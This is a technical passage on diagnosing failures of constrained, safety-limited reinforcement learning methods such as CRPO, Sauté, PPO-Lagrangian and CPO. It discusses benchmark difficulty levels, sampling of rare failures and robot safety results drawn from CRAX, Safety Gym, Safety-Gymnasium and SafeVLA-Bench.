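CRPO switches between improving reward and reducing cost, so it needs no coefficient. With exact measurements and small steps, the shortcut agent would hover around p = 0.1. CRPO can also work well on a harder task, Point Goal. In an example episode from Tomilin and colleagues, a CRPO agent steered around most hazards and reached 31 goals, compared with 33 for unconstrained PPO.

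The switch depends only on whether the measured cost is above or below the limit, not on the size of the excess. When costs are rare, most batches contain fewer accidents than average, so the switch selects reward too often. With 30 episodes per batch and equal steps in both directions, p settles near 0.12, where half the batches show a cost of 0.1 or less. With ten episodes per batch, it settles near 0.16. A multiplier doesn't have this bias because it weights each batch by its excess, so one bad batch can outweigh several good ones.

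CRPO also tends to swing between steps that optimize only reward and steps that optimize only cost. Wagner and colleagues describe a successor, PCRPO, that averages the reward and cost gradients when it optimizes both. If the gradients conflict, it first removes from each the part that works against the other.

Sauté, the state-augmentation method, tracks the agent's remaining safety budget z, which starts at 1 and changes at every step:

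z ← (z − c/d) / γ_b,

where γ_b is the budget discount. Once z reaches zero, the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. Because the agent can see z, it can learn to take risks while there is budget left and to be careful when there isn't.

The discount factor γ_b changes how strictly the budget limits the agent. With γ_b = 1 and d = 25, the agent is allowed exactly 25 steps in hazards. An agent early in training that is in hazards a tenth of the time uses these up after about 250 steps. For the remaining 750 steps of the episode, it gets the penalty whatever it does, so it learns almost nothing about the task. With γ_b = 0.99, unused budget grows by about 1% per step. An agent that avoids hazards for 300 steps then has about 20 times its original budget, and the limit no longer restrains it.

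In the settings sweep that Tomilin and colleagues ran, Sauté either ignored the limit or earned almost no reward, depending on the value of this discount. In the main results, Sauté kept within the limit on the easiest Reacher Reach and Walker Pathway tasks but otherwise ignored it, behaving much like unconstrained PPO. For this family of methods, a violation may therefore reflect one setting more than the environment.

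### Signs in the curves, and tests

To recognise a faulty update rule, the researcher needs to plot the cost and λ together for every update, not just their final values. For methods without a multiplier, the log should record the penalty coefficient, the kind of step the algorithm took, or the step at which the safety budget ran out.

| Sign in the logs | Probable fault | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and λ swing with the same period, and λ peaks after cost | λ lags behind the policy | Change λ's step size and measure the period |
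| Cost is almost zero while λ is high and falls slowly | λ overshot | Restart from the same policy with a smaller λ |
| Cost stays above the limit while λ or κ sits at its maximum | The maximum is too low | Raise it |
| CPO's forecasts of cost differ from the costs it then measures | Linear forecast or noise | Shrink the trust region, then enlarge the batch |
| Most steps reduce only cost, and reward stays flat | Recovery has taken over | Require only part of the cost reduction |

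In the first test, making λ's step size four times as large should roughly halve the period of the swings, because the period in the shortcut example is proportional to one over the square root of the product of the two step sizes. If the period doesn't change, the swings have another cause, such as an agent that repeatedly forgets a hazard and meets it again.

Freezing λ at its recent average is another quick check. If the cost was swinging because λ and the policy were reacting to each other, the swings should stop. The cost may then drift away from the limit, because the best policy for a fixed λ doesn't always have a cost at the limit. If the cost keeps swinging with λ frozen, the multiplier updates aren't the cause.

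For CPO, the two changes in the table separate the two kinds of error. A smaller trust region makes the straight-line forecast more accurate but doesn't reduce the noise in the measurement of the current cost. A larger batch reduces that noise, but the error from approximating a curve with a straight line remains. The total amount of policy change should stay roughly equal across the runs being compared, which may require more updates. Otherwise, a run that is too short will look like a failure of the method.

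Running the method without learned critics can also test whether critic errors are the problem. Wagner and colleagues ran SB-TRPO both with learned critics and with advantage estimates taken directly from the recorded episodes. After they raised β from 0.75 to 0.8 in the version with critics, both versions reached similar levels of safety and reward, so critic errors probably weren't what held the method back on those tasks.

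If the cost is fine but the reward is low, the ordinary training settings are worth checking before the constraint rule. Tomilin and colleagues found that the cost of PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID and FOCOPS stayed close to the limit under most of the settings they tried, while reward depended mainly on the settings that all PPO methods share. On Point Push, lowering the clip setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81.

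The most general test changes only the update rule. The researcher saves the policy and its critics from the middle of a failing run, then continues training from there with several rules, using several seeds and the same number of steps for each. Suitable rules include PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian with a proportional term, and a cautious switching rule, which fail in quite different ways. If one rule brings the cost within the limit and keeps the reward, the original rule was at fault. If they all fail, the cause is more likely the experience or the cost estimates they share.

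## Testing across levels of difficulty

The tests described so far show why one method failed in one environment. A broader claim, such as "PPO-Lagrangian can't teach a four-legged robot to walk safely", requires results from several environments that differ in known ways.

In Safety Gym, PPO-Lagrangian had an average return of 0.0 with the four-legged robot Doggo. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the same algorithm and robot on more tasks. On the easiest Goal task, PPO-Lagrangian earned 5% of unconstrained PPO's reward, at zero cost. But on Circle, where Doggo has to move along a circle without crossing the walls beside it, PPO-Lagrangian earned 77% of PPO's reward and used less than half of the cost limit. Doggo can therefore learn to walk under a constraint. The difficulty seems to come from combining its body with a floor of scattered goals and hazards.

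The level of difficulty can affect a comparison of methods as much as the task does. At Level 1 in CRAX, the baseline that subtracts the cost, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the reward met the cost limit on seven of the eight tasks. PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the weight during training, also met it on seven. At Level 3, the baseline met the limit on two tasks and PPO-Lagrangian on all eight. A researcher who tested only Level 1 would have seen no safety advantage in adjusting the weight.

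The best method can also change from level to level. On Walker Pathway, P3O earned the highest reward within the limit at Level 1, unconstrained PPO did at Level 2, and the fixed-weight baseline did at Level 3. FOCOPS came first on Point Push at all three levels, but on Walker Pathway it earned less than a fifth of the highest reward within the limit at every level.

### Changing one thing at a time

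In the simplest series of levels, only one parameter changes, so it is the likely cause of any change in the results. The table lists the parameter that Tomilin and colleagues vary in each CRAX task.

| Task | Parameter | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | Pass-through + solid hazards | 12 + 0 | 8 + 8 | 12 + 8 |
| Point Circle | Distance to boundary / hazards | 1.125 / 0 | 1.05 / 1 | 0.975 / 2 |
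| Point Push | Speed of the target | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Reacher Reach | Hazards | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Walker Pathway | Largest gap between hazards | 6 m | 4 m | 2 m |
| Humanoid Height | Height limit | 1.30 m | 1.15 m | 1.00 m |
| Spider Lift | Feet that must stay off the ground | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Humanoid Velocity | Speed limit, relative to an unconstrained agent | 100% | 75% | 50% |

The Point Goal levels differ in more than one parameter. The number of pass-through hazards falls and then rises again, Level 2 introduces solid hazards, Level 3 adds cubes to the cylinders, and the goals shrink. A cleaner series would keep the same goals and 12 pass-through hazards at every level, and vary only the number of solid hazards, all of one shape, from 0 to 4 to 8. Point Circle has a similar problem, because Level 1 limits the robot's position along only one axis and the other levels limit it along both.

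In the last five tasks of the table, the parameter changes only what counts as unsafe. The hazards on Reacher Reach and Walker Pathway don't block the robot, and the other three tasks have no hazards to run into. An agent that ignores cost therefore faces the same problem at every level, so its reward should vary only by chance. Researchers can check this with an unconstrained run at each level.

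PPO passes the check on Reacher Reach, with rewards of 205.9, 203.6 and 206.2. But on Humanoid Velocity, its rewards are 5,376, 5,966 and 2,583. PPO doesn't account for the speed limit, so the drop at Level 3 must come from chance or some other difference between the runs. A constrained method's reward could halve for the same reason, so a drop of that size on this task isn't good evidence that the constraint caused it.

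Another check is possible when a harder level only tightens the same rule, because the best attainable reward then can't rise. Humanoid Height lowers the ceiling from 1.15 metres at Level 2 to 1.00 metre at Level 3, and a humanoid that stays under the lower ceiling also stays under the higher one. Yet PPOPID's reward rose from 1,087 at Level 2 to 2,658 at Level 3, with costs of 5.4 and 6.0. Its Level 3 policies would have met the limit at Level 2 and earned more than twice as much as the policies it learned there. The low reward at Level 2 therefore reflects poor learning or bad luck, not a constraint that left little reward to earn.

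Three levels of difficulty are often too few to show where a method starts to fail. On Walker Pathway, PPO-Lagrangian's reward was 8,974 when the largest gap was six metres, 6,823 at four metres and 2,076 at two metres. Runs at 3.5, 3 and 2.5 metres would show whether the reward declines steadily or drops sharply at a particular gap, perhaps one close to the length of the walker's stride. A steady decline would suggest a growing conflict between reward and safety, while a sharp drop would suggest that the walker needs a new gait and hasn't found it.

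### Combining difficulties, and paying for the runs

Changing one parameter at a time can't reveal difficulties that appear only in combination, as Doggo's did, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With four parameters at three settings each, changing one at a time takes 9 configurations, while testing every combination takes 81. With ten seeds per configuration, that is 90 runs or 810. A 500-million-step PPO run on Reacher Reach takes 13 minutes in CRAX, so on one graphics processor 90 runs would take about 20 hours and 810 would take a little over a week. Constrained methods would probably take longer, because most of them also train a cost critic.

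Dulac-Arnold and colleagues first varied delays, sensor noise and other real-world difficulties separately, then combined a subset of them at settings chosen from the separate tests. This took fewer runs than testing every combination. Two leading algorithms, trained without regard to safety constraints, quickly failed in the combined version even when each difficulty was mild. A study of constrained methods could test hazards, robot bodies and cost limits in the same way, starting with the pairs that seem most likely to interact.

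The training budget also affects the comparison. Tomilin and colleagues gave every method 500 million steps at every level. Equal budgets show how much a method can learn from a fixed amount of experience, but a low reward at Level 3 may only mean that learning there takes longer. If the reward is still rising when training ends, the researcher should extend the run. Repeating the comparison with, for example, twice the steps at Level 2 and four times the steps at Level 3 would help distinguish a method that learns slowly from one that has stopped improving. The report should give both budgets, because otherwise the extra training could hide the added difficulty.

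Hyperparameters can also favour the easy levels. Tomilin and colleagues swept hyperparameters only at Level 1, on three tasks. In one sweep, raising the entropy coefficient tripled PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Reacher Reach. If the harder levels need more exploration, part of the fall in reward across levels could come from using hyperparameters that suit Level 1 better. A small sweep at Level 3 would test this.

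Tests at every level should also use the same code. On Car Button, Ji and colleagues found that the cost of FOCOPS was 1.2 times the limit with their own implementation and 6.0 times with the original, a larger difference than many of those between levels.

### Layouts the agent hasn't seen

A policy can do well at a level by learning behavior that suits particular layouts. Safety Gym guards against this by changing the layout at the start of every episode. Because positions vary continuously, the robot almost never encounters the same layout twice. Ray and colleagues did not divide the layouts into training and test sets, but their software allows this.

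A random sample of held-out layouts would add little to an ordinary evaluation. A harder test holds out a whole type of layout. For example, the researcher could train the agent only on layouts where hazards are at least half a metre apart, then test it only on layouts with narrower gaps. A large rise in cost would show that the policy learned to avoid the arrangements in its training layouts and not hazards in general. The researcher should also train a second agent on the narrow layouts. If that agent can't keep its cost down either, the layouts are simply harder.

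An average over layouts can hide a layout where the policy is unsafe. The constraint defined in CRAX requires the expected cost to stay within the limit from every starting state, but the reported cost is an average over episodes. Suppose a policy has an expected cost of 10 on nine layouts and 110 on a tenth. The average is 20, below the limit of 25, but the policy violates the constraint because its expected cost on the tenth layout is far above the limit. Running several episodes on each saved layout would reveal this. With only one episode per layout, a high cost could come from either a dangerous layout or an unlucky episode.

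Saved layouts also make comparisons between methods more precise. Suppose the episode costs of two policies each have a standard deviation of 20. With 100 different layouts for each policy, the difference between their mean costs has a standard error of 2.8. If both policies use the same 100 layouts and their costs have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to √(2 × 20² × (1 − 0.8)/100), or about 1.3. Without shared layouts, reaching the same precision would take about 500 episodes per policy.

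### How a method can look safer on harder tasks

Safety Gym has two levels with hazards. The table shows results averaged over nine environments at each level. Return and violation are relative to unconstrained PPO at the same level, so PPO always scores 1.

| Method | Return, Level 1 | Return, Level 2 | Violation, Level 1 | Violation, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.354 | 0.126 | 0.034 | 0.019 |
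| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.509 | 0.153 | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| CPO | 0.946 | 0.621 | 0.757 | 0.428 |
| TRPO | 1.127 | 1.061 | 1.225 | 1.040 |

PPO-Lagrangian lost almost two thirds of its relative return at Level 2, while its violation stayed close to zero. Every method in the table, including TRPO, which ignores costs, looked safer on the more crowded floors when judged by violation alone.

The scoring explains at least part of this, because it divides each method's excess cost by PPO's, and PPO's is larger at Level 2. If a method exceeds the limit by 2 at both levels, while PPO exceeds it by 50 at the easier level and 100 at Level 2, the method's score falls from 0.04 to 0.02 without any change in its own behaviour. The fall in CPO's score is therefore not evidence that CPO handles crowded floors better. A comparison across levels should also include the raw costs.

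Level 2 also adds new kinds of cost. Hitting a vase in the Goal task or a pillar in the Push task incurs a cost at Level 2 but not at Level 1. The results therefore don't separate the loss of return caused by denser hazards from the loss caused by the new kinds of cost.

In CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on 88% of tasks at Level 1 and on 100% at Levels 2 and 3. The apparent improvement comes from a single task, Point Circle, where its mean cost fell from 25.3 at Level 1 to 24.2 at Level 2. PPO-Lagrangian's reward changed much more. The table gives its reward at each level, both as a raw value and as a percentage of PPO's.

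| Task | Reward at Levels 1, 2 and 3 | Share of PPO's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 34.3, 16.7, 7.0 | 94%, 56%, 27% |
| Point Circle | 89.9, 64.5, 53.5 | 71%, 51%, 42% |
| Point Push | 26.6, 10.9, 5.8 | 41%, 20%, 12% |
| Reacher Reach | 100.2, 66.6, 18.5 | 49%, 33%, 9% |
| Walker Pathway | 8,974, 6,823, 2,076 | 109%, 65%, 19% |
| Humanoid Height | 2,793, 1,703, 1,984 | 53%, 48%, 51% |
| Spider Lift | 15.5, 4.9, 0.0 | 92%, 29%, 0% |
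| Humanoid Velocity | 2,443, 1,594, 844 | 45%, 27%, 33% |

On six of the eight tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's share of PPO's reward fell with each increase in difficulty. The shares on Humanoid Height and Humanoid Velocity are harder to interpret because PPO's own reward varied so much between levels. If that variation was due to chance, PPO's average reward over all three levels is a better baseline. With that baseline, PPO-Lagrangian's share on Humanoid Velocity falls from 53% to 34% to 18%.

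A less active robot has fewer chances to do something unsafe. Suppose a robot reaches 30 goals per episode on an easy floor and spends one step in a hazard for each, or 30 steps in total. On a crowded floor, it reaches only five goals but spends four steps in hazards for each, or 20 in total. If the limit is 25 steps per episode, the robot meets it only on the crowded floor, even though it spends four times as many steps in hazards per goal there.

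Something similar happened on Point Goal, where PPO-Lagrangian's cost fell from 24.9 at Level 1 to 18.8 at Level 3, but its cost per unit of reward rose from 0.73 to 2.7. Reward is only a rough substitute for the number of goals reached, since the robot also earns reward for getting closer to them. Logging goals and distance travelled would give a better measure.

PPO-Lagrangian could have earned much more reward at the harder levels of Point Goal without exceeding the limit. At Level 1, it earned the highest reward of any method within the limit. At Level 2, it earned less than a quarter as much as FOCOPS, and at Level 3 an eighth as much as P3O, both of which were also within the limit. If a method matches the reward of the best known safe policy at each level, any drop in its reward is due to the levels' difficulty. PPO-Lagrangian fell behind, so most of its lost reward on this task comes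 from the method or its settings.

### Does a higher level mean a harder task?

The same Point Goal results raise doubts about the difficulty levels. FOCOPS earned rewards of 37.2 at Level 1, 73.3 at Level 2 and 63.6 at Level 3, with costs of 25.1, 24.6 and 26.6. PPO, which was free to ignore the hazards, never earned more than 36.6. It is unclear why smaller goals and more obstacles would let a constrained robot earn nearly twice as much.

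P3O and Sauté show the same pattern as FOCOPS. From Level 1 to Level 2, P3O's reward rose from 33.6 to 64.1 and Sauté's from 33.9 to 61.3. Sauté largely failed to enforce the limit on this task, with costs of 94 or more at every level, so careful handling of the constraint can't explain its gain. The other five methods all earned less reward at Level 2 than at Level 1. The published scores don't show what the three methods whose reward rose have in common.

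Running the policies FOCOPS learned at Level 2 on the Level 1 floors, without further training, would help explain why FOCOPS earned more reward at Level 2 than any method did at Level 1. If the policies still earned about 70, Level 1 would allow much more reward than any method found there, and all eight methods got stuck. If they earned about 37, the levels would differ in how much reward they offer. Counting goals would also help. PPO reached 33 goals in one Level 1 episode, roughly one per unit of its average reward. If FOCOPS reached only 35 goals for its reward of 73 at Level 2, the reward function or its scale must differ between the runs.

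Until someone finds the cause, Point Goal's level numbers are only labels for three different settings. The levels of the other tasks are more plausibly ordered by difficulty, especially in Height, Lift and Velocity, where each level's rule is a stricter version of the previous one. Even in those three tasks, the order applies only to the best attainable reward, and a particular learner may do better at a stricter level.

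The size of the control problem is an unreliable measure of difficulty. In experiments by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, a four-legged robot had 78 sensor readings and 12 controls, compared with 18 and 6 for a two-legged walker. The algorithms learned to control the four-legged robot faster because it is more stable. Adding meaningless random readings slowed learning slightly in some cases, but on three of the four tasks the algorithms still reached their usual performance.

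How far an unconstrained agent exceeds the limit shows how strongly a constraint binds, but not how hard it is to learn to obey it. In Safety-Gymnasium, the cost of PPO, an unconstrained method, was 38 times the limit on Ant Velocity, yet all eight constrained methods met the limit. On Point Goal, PPO's cost was only 1.9 times the limit, but four of the eight constrained methods exceeded it. Ant Velocity's speed limit is easy to obey because the robot can always slow down and the rule is the same in every episode. On Point Goal, the robot has to find a safe route through a new layout each time.

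### Changing the robot, the sensors or the setting

Safety-Gymnasium varies the robots and tasks as well as the number of hazards. It adds two robots to Safety Gym's three and includes tasks with speed limits, realistic camera images and a pair of robotic hands. In some tasks, several agents each control part of one body. Ji and colleagues ran 16 algorithms across 54 environments.

Only the robot changes across their results for the Level 1 Goal task. The table gives reward relative to PPO's, followed by cost as a multiple of the limit.

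| Robot | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.47 / 1.50 | 0.72 / 0.91 | 0.78 / 1.10 |
| Car | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.82 / 1.09 | 0.78 / 1.63 |
| Racecar | 0.26 / 0.51 | 1.19 / 0.77 | 1.18 / 2.58 |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.26 / 0.94 | 0.25 / 0.74 | 0.19 / 0.55 |
| Doggo (four legs) | 0.05 / 0.00 | 0.18 / 0.69 | 0.30 / 0.50 |

PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit only with the simplest robot, and CPO exceeded it with all three wheeled or sliding robots but neither walking robot. Safety Gym and CRAX show the same pattern, with methods often looking safest when they earn the least reward. But CPO's result with Doggo is better than a robot would get by standing still. It earned 30% of PPO's reward at half the limit, which is evidence that safe walking is possible on this task.

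Dividing control of one body among several agents may also cause some methods to exceed the limit. CPO met the limit on all six single-agent speed tasks, but MACPO, its multi-agent version, exceeded it on four of seven similar tasks, by up to 30%. The multi-agent version of PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on all seven. This suggests that MACPO's failures come more from CPO's constrained step than from dividing control, though the single-agent and multi-agent tasks don't use exactly the same robots.

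An average over tasks can also hide a violation on one of them. Ji and colleagues report that every safe algorithm met the cost limit on average across the speed tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian's average cost was 0.98 times the limit, but only because low costs on other tasks offset its cost on Humanoid Velocity, which was 2.38 times the limit.

Other benchmarks change the whole setting. Tomilin and colleagues describe HASARD as a set of camera-based tasks in a first-person shooter game, and SafeOR-Gym as a collection of practical problems from operations research, the study of planning and resource allocation. A method that succeeds in these different settings is probably more general than one that succeeds on three floors with different numbers of hazards. But a failure in a new setting is harder to diagnose, because the observations, actions and costs have all changed at once.

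### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and written instructions, such as a request to put a bottle in a rack. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models act safely when they complete a task. They used unchanged tasks from two existing simulated benchmarks, LIBERO for tabletop tasks and RoboCasa-365 for kitchen tasks, and checked recordings of each episode against safety rules.

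The rules cover eight kinds of problem. For example, a contact force must not exceed 200 newtons, the robot must not move a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres, and a held object must not tilt by more than 15 degrees while the robot carries it. A rule applies only where it makes sense, so a bottle may tilt when the task is to slide it into a wine rack. The limits apply at every step rather than on average across episodes, so a single violation makes an episode unsafe.

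Fifteen models completed more than 90% of the LIBERO tasks, but 18% to 28% of their episodes were unsafe. In RoboCasa-365, 38% to 56% of each model's successful episodes broke at least one rule. The two benchmarks differ in tasks, models and applicable rules, and Fan and colleagues don't compare results between them, so the higher RoboCasa-365 figures aren't evidence that safety declines as tasks get harder.

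These failures resemble those of unconstrained PPO more than those of a constrained method, because success on the original benchmarks depends only on reaching the goal, and the test doesn't require a model to have trained under the safety rules. The results show that task success doesn't reliably indicate safety, but they can't show whether a multiplier or a cost critic would fail in such models.

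They contain another example of a weak policy that can look safe. The model OpenVLA-7B had the lowest average share of episodes that were both successful and unsafe, at 10.8%. But 22.6% of its episodes were unsafe in total, so more than half of its unsafe episodes were also failures. If harder tasks made a model succeed less often, its count of unsafe successes could fall even if it hit the furniture just as often.

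Fan and colleagues also measure how serious the worst violation in an episode was. For a force limit of 200 newtons, they set 400 newtons as severe and calculate

severity = min(1, (force − 200)/(400 − 200)).

A contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005, one of 300 newtons scores 0.5, and one of 500 newtons scores 1. The same formula, with different thresholds, applies to tilt and displacement. It separates near misses from serious violations, although equal scores for a tilt and an impact don't mean equal harm.

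In a further experiment, one model learned to favour safer behaviour from pairs of recorded episodes with safety labels. The share of safe episodes on one group of LIBERO tasks rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three seeds. The same rules were used to label the episodes and to test the model, so the gain may not extend to dangers that the rules don't cover.

Ji and colleagues also cite studies in which safe reinforcement learning made the output of language models that produce only text less toxic. A difficulty series for these models could vary how strongly a prompt invites a harmful answer. Each level would also need harmless prompts with similar wording, to detect a model that meets the limit on harmful answers by refusing every request.

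### Changing the conditions after training

Ray et al. and Tomilin et al. report how well agents perform at the difficulty level where they trained. These results show whether a method can learn to cope with a crowded floor. A designer may also need to know whether a policy trained on a sparse floor stays safe on a crowded one, which requires testing it there without retraining.

The multiplier λ gives no protection in that test, because it affects the policy only during training. Suppose a robot trains among 12 hazards and its cost is exactly at the limit of 25. If it keeps hitting each hazard equally often when there are 20, its cost rises to 25 × 20/12, or about 42. To stay within the limit with 20 hazards, it would have needed a cost of at most 15 with 12. Real costs may rise faster, since dodging one hazard can send the robot into another.

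A simple test is to train one agent at each of three difficulty levels and test every agent at all three, which gives nine results. If the agent trained at Level 1 breaks the limit at Level 3 but the agent trained at Level 3 meets it, the method can handle Level 3, and the first agent failed because the conditions changed. If both agents break the limit at Level 3, training there doesn't solve the problem, and the next step is to examine the method or the task. An agent trained at Level 3 that does badly at Level 1 may have learned to be cautious everywhere.

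Ray and colleagues propose two tests in which the agent continues to learn after the environment changes. The first keeps the task but changes the safety requirements, for example from Level 1 to Level 2 of Goal, and measures how quickly the agent adapts. The second keeps the safety requirements but changes the task, for example from Goal to Push. The agent may forget how to avoid hazards while it learns to push the box. The log should therefore show the cost from the first episodes after the change, because an average over the whole second phase could hide a short period of dangerous behaviour.

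Conditions can also change in ways that a hazard count doesn't measure, such as worn motors, a heavier load or a slower response to commands. Ji and colleagues mention safe-control-gym, a benchmark that can disturb a robot's controls and alter its mass properties. A useful test increases one disturbance in small steps, without retraining, until the cost reaches the limit. This gives a margin in physical units, such as "safe with up to 20% more weight", which is more useful to an engineer than a level number.

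Changing the simulator can affect how quickly an agent learns and how far it exceeds the cost limit during training, even when the final scores are similar. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on closely matched versions of Ant Velocity in CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, with ten seeds each. In both, the agents reached a reward of nearly 3,000 and a cost that fluctuated around 25. But learning levelled off after about 1.0 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, and the agents in CRAX exceeded the cost limit by less. The simulators handle contact forces differently, and the PPO implementations also differ.

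### Searching for rare failures

Testing on random layouts is an inefficient way to find rare failures. Suppose one layout in 1,000 has a very narrow gap, and the robot hits a hazard in 10% of episodes with such a gap and never otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 0.0001, so a test of 1,000 random episodes has about a 90% chance of finding no failures.

If the researcher instead gives half of the test layouts a narrow gap, the robot fails in about 5% of episodes, or about 50 times in 1,000 episodes. This rate is much higher than in normal use, but the researcher can correct it with a method called importance sampling. Narrow gaps make up 0.001 of normal layouts and 0.5 of test layouts, so the researcher multiplies each failure by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, which is the correct rate, with an error of about 14%.

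This works only if the researcher already suspects narrow gaps. Otherwise, a program can search for dangerous layouts by repeatedly moving hazards slightly and keeping the changes that raise the robot's cost. The researcher can use the cost critic to choose where to begin, but some searches should start from random layouts because the critic tends to underestimate cost where the robot has had few accidents.

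A search that only maximises cost may also produce layouts where no policy could keep the robot away from the hazards, and these can't be used to judge the tested policy. The search should look for layouts where the tested policy has a high cost and some other policy, or a hand-written route, has a low one. In each of these layouts, the tested policy made an avoidable mistake, and the layout can serve as a starting point for more training.

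This kind of search doesn't show how common failures are unless the researcher knows how often each kind of layout occurs in normal use. Finding no failures doesn't prove that the robot is safe, because the search may have got stuck or the danger may come from something it didn't vary. After retraining the robot on the failures found, the researcher needs to run a fresh search, since the robot may have learned to handle only those layouts.

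### Painted circles and real dangers

Results from any of these benchmarks may not carry over to real hazards. A hazard in Safety Gym is often a circle on the floor that only adds 1 to a counter, and a robot that learns to avoid it may be no better at avoiding a child or a wet patch. Ray and colleagues describe their hazards as inspired by practical safety problems in robotics, not as exact simulations of them. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to complex, safety-critical uses, and that their constraints leave out concerns specific to people working alongside machines.

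As the objection says, a cost of 24 in CRAX doesn't predict how many accidents a real robot will have, and neither does the level at which a method fails. Fan and colleagues tried to make their thresholds more realistic by taking them from safety standards, hardware limits and other outside references. Their force limit, for example, comes from a standard for robots that work near people. Even so, they warn that meeting the thresholds in simulation doesn't certify a robot as safe. In a small trial, a real robot arm also sometimes completed tasks unsafely.

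Benchmarks are more useful for finding faults in a method than for predicting whether those faults will matter on a real robot. A multiplier that adjusts too late, or a cost critic trained on too few accidents, can fail in the same way whether the hazard is a painted circle or a staircase, because the algorithm receives only a number. How much the fault matters depends on how often the robot's sensors miss the danger and how well the cost reflects the harm, and a designer has to measure both on the robot itself.

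## A worked diagnosis from published results

When a constrained agent fails, the researcher has to decide which test to run first. Some tests need only a saved policy and an hour of evaluation, while others need dozens of new training runs. The table lists common symptoms, starting with those that take the least compute to explain. A "set of runs" means one training run per seed.

| Price | Symptom | Likely cause | Run that decides |
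|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation only | Mean cost is near the limit, but seeds or episodes differ widely | A few bad seeds or episodes behind a good average | Test each seed's saved policy on several hundred episodes |
| Evaluation only | No trained policy meets the limit | The limit may be infeasible | Test hand-written policies, such as standing still, then train on cost alone |
| Evaluation only | λ climbs, but the same violations continue | The cost critic ranks actions wrongly | Simulate different actions from saved states and compare their costs with the predictions |
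| Part of a run | Cost and λ swing with the same period | λ lags behind the policy | Continue from a saved policy with λ frozen |
| Part of a run | Cost is far below the limit while λ is high | λ overshot | Continue from a saved policy with a smaller λ |
| One set of runs | Reward is low, whatever the cost | The agent can't learn the task at all | Train without the constraint |
| One set of runs | The agent never visits part of the floor | Too little exploration | Start episodes near the goal or partway along the route |
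| One set of runs | Most batches contain no cost | Too few accidents to learn from | Start some episodes shortly before past accidents |
| Several sets | Cost is at the limit, but another method earns far more reward within it | Poor general training settings | Vary the clip, entropy coefficient and learning rate, and leave the constraint alone |
| Several sets | Reward falls as the limit tightens | A real conflict between reward and safety | Sweep the limit, then repeat at other difficulty levels |

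The order of tests should depend on how likely each one is to find the fault, as well as how long it takes. Suppose a one-hour test has a 10% chance of finding the fault and a four-hour test has a 60% chance. Starting with the short test takes 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 hours on average, and starting with the long one takes 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.4 hours. A researcher who has good reason to suspect one cause should therefore test for it early, even if the test is slow.

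Several recent papers include runs like these, usually to promote a new method. *PPO-EAL* (2026) reports results for individual seeds on a four-legged robot. Without one of the method's stabilising terms, reward was generally strong across seeds, but several runs exceeded the motor torque limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) loosens a strict constraint to a tolerance of 0.1 to avoid overcautious policies. Training with both versions would show how much the strict constraint reduces reward.

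Cost swings illustrate why a run meant to identify a cause should change as little as possible. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the controller that sets the multiplier λ and reports less oscillation. *SGPC* (2026) also attributes the swings to the multiplier, but it changes the policy updates instead, guiding each one towards a nearby, safer policy. If both methods can reduce the swings, the success of either doesn't prove what caused them. Freezing λ is a more direct test and needs no new algorithm.

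### What a textbook's table leaves out

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, has a similar table of eight common failures in safe reinforcement learning. Bista attributes swings in cost to multiplier updates that are too aggressive or too late, which is consistent with the table above. Bista's table also includes problems missing from the one above, such as collisions between agents and policies that fail after training on recorded data. One row covers safety filters, which replace an unsafe action before the robot carries it out. If the critic then learns from the action the policy proposed instead of the one the robot took, its estimates will be wrong.

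The last column of Bista's table lists things to inspect, such as λ or the cost critic's calibration, while the table above lists experiments. Inspection takes less work and will catch many programming errors, but most readings have more than one possible cause. For example, a high λ may mean that the multiplier overshot or that the task needs a strong penalty, and only a run with a different λ can distinguish these explanations.

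The more important difference concerns "uselessly conservative" policies. Bista's table gives two likely causes, a multiplier that is too large and a cost critic that overestimates risk, both of which are part of the constraint handling. The table doesn't mention the underlying reinforcement learner, which Bista covers in a chapter on failure modes. There, Bista links an early collapse in entropy to weak exploration, and sudden jumps in the policy to a large learning rate or too many passes over old data. A reader with an overcautious agent would have no particular reason to consult that chapter.

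Bista's debugging order puts tuning last, after checks of the environment, the reward, the code and the evaluation, which is sensible because tuning can hide a bug. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) describes a tool that automates some of the early checks for ordinary deep reinforcement learning by detecting known symptoms during training and suggesting fixes. Once those checks are done, changing a general training setting is also a diagnostic experiment, and on one CRAX task that experiment located the fault.

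### A low reward on Point Push

In Point Push, a simple robot has to push a block to a target. It earns reward for approaching the block, moving it closer to the target and delivering it. Only the robot's own contact with hazards adds to the cost, so the block can pass through them freely. On the easiest level, where the target stays still, PPO-Lagrangian finished with a mean cost of 17.6 and a reward of 26.6. The cost limit was 25, so the policy met the constraint.

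Whether 26.6 is a poor result depends on what was attainable. Unconstrained PPO earned a reward of 64.5 at a cost of 227.7, about nine times the limit. The robot can therefore learn the task with its body and sensors, but the cost limit rules out the policy PPO learned.

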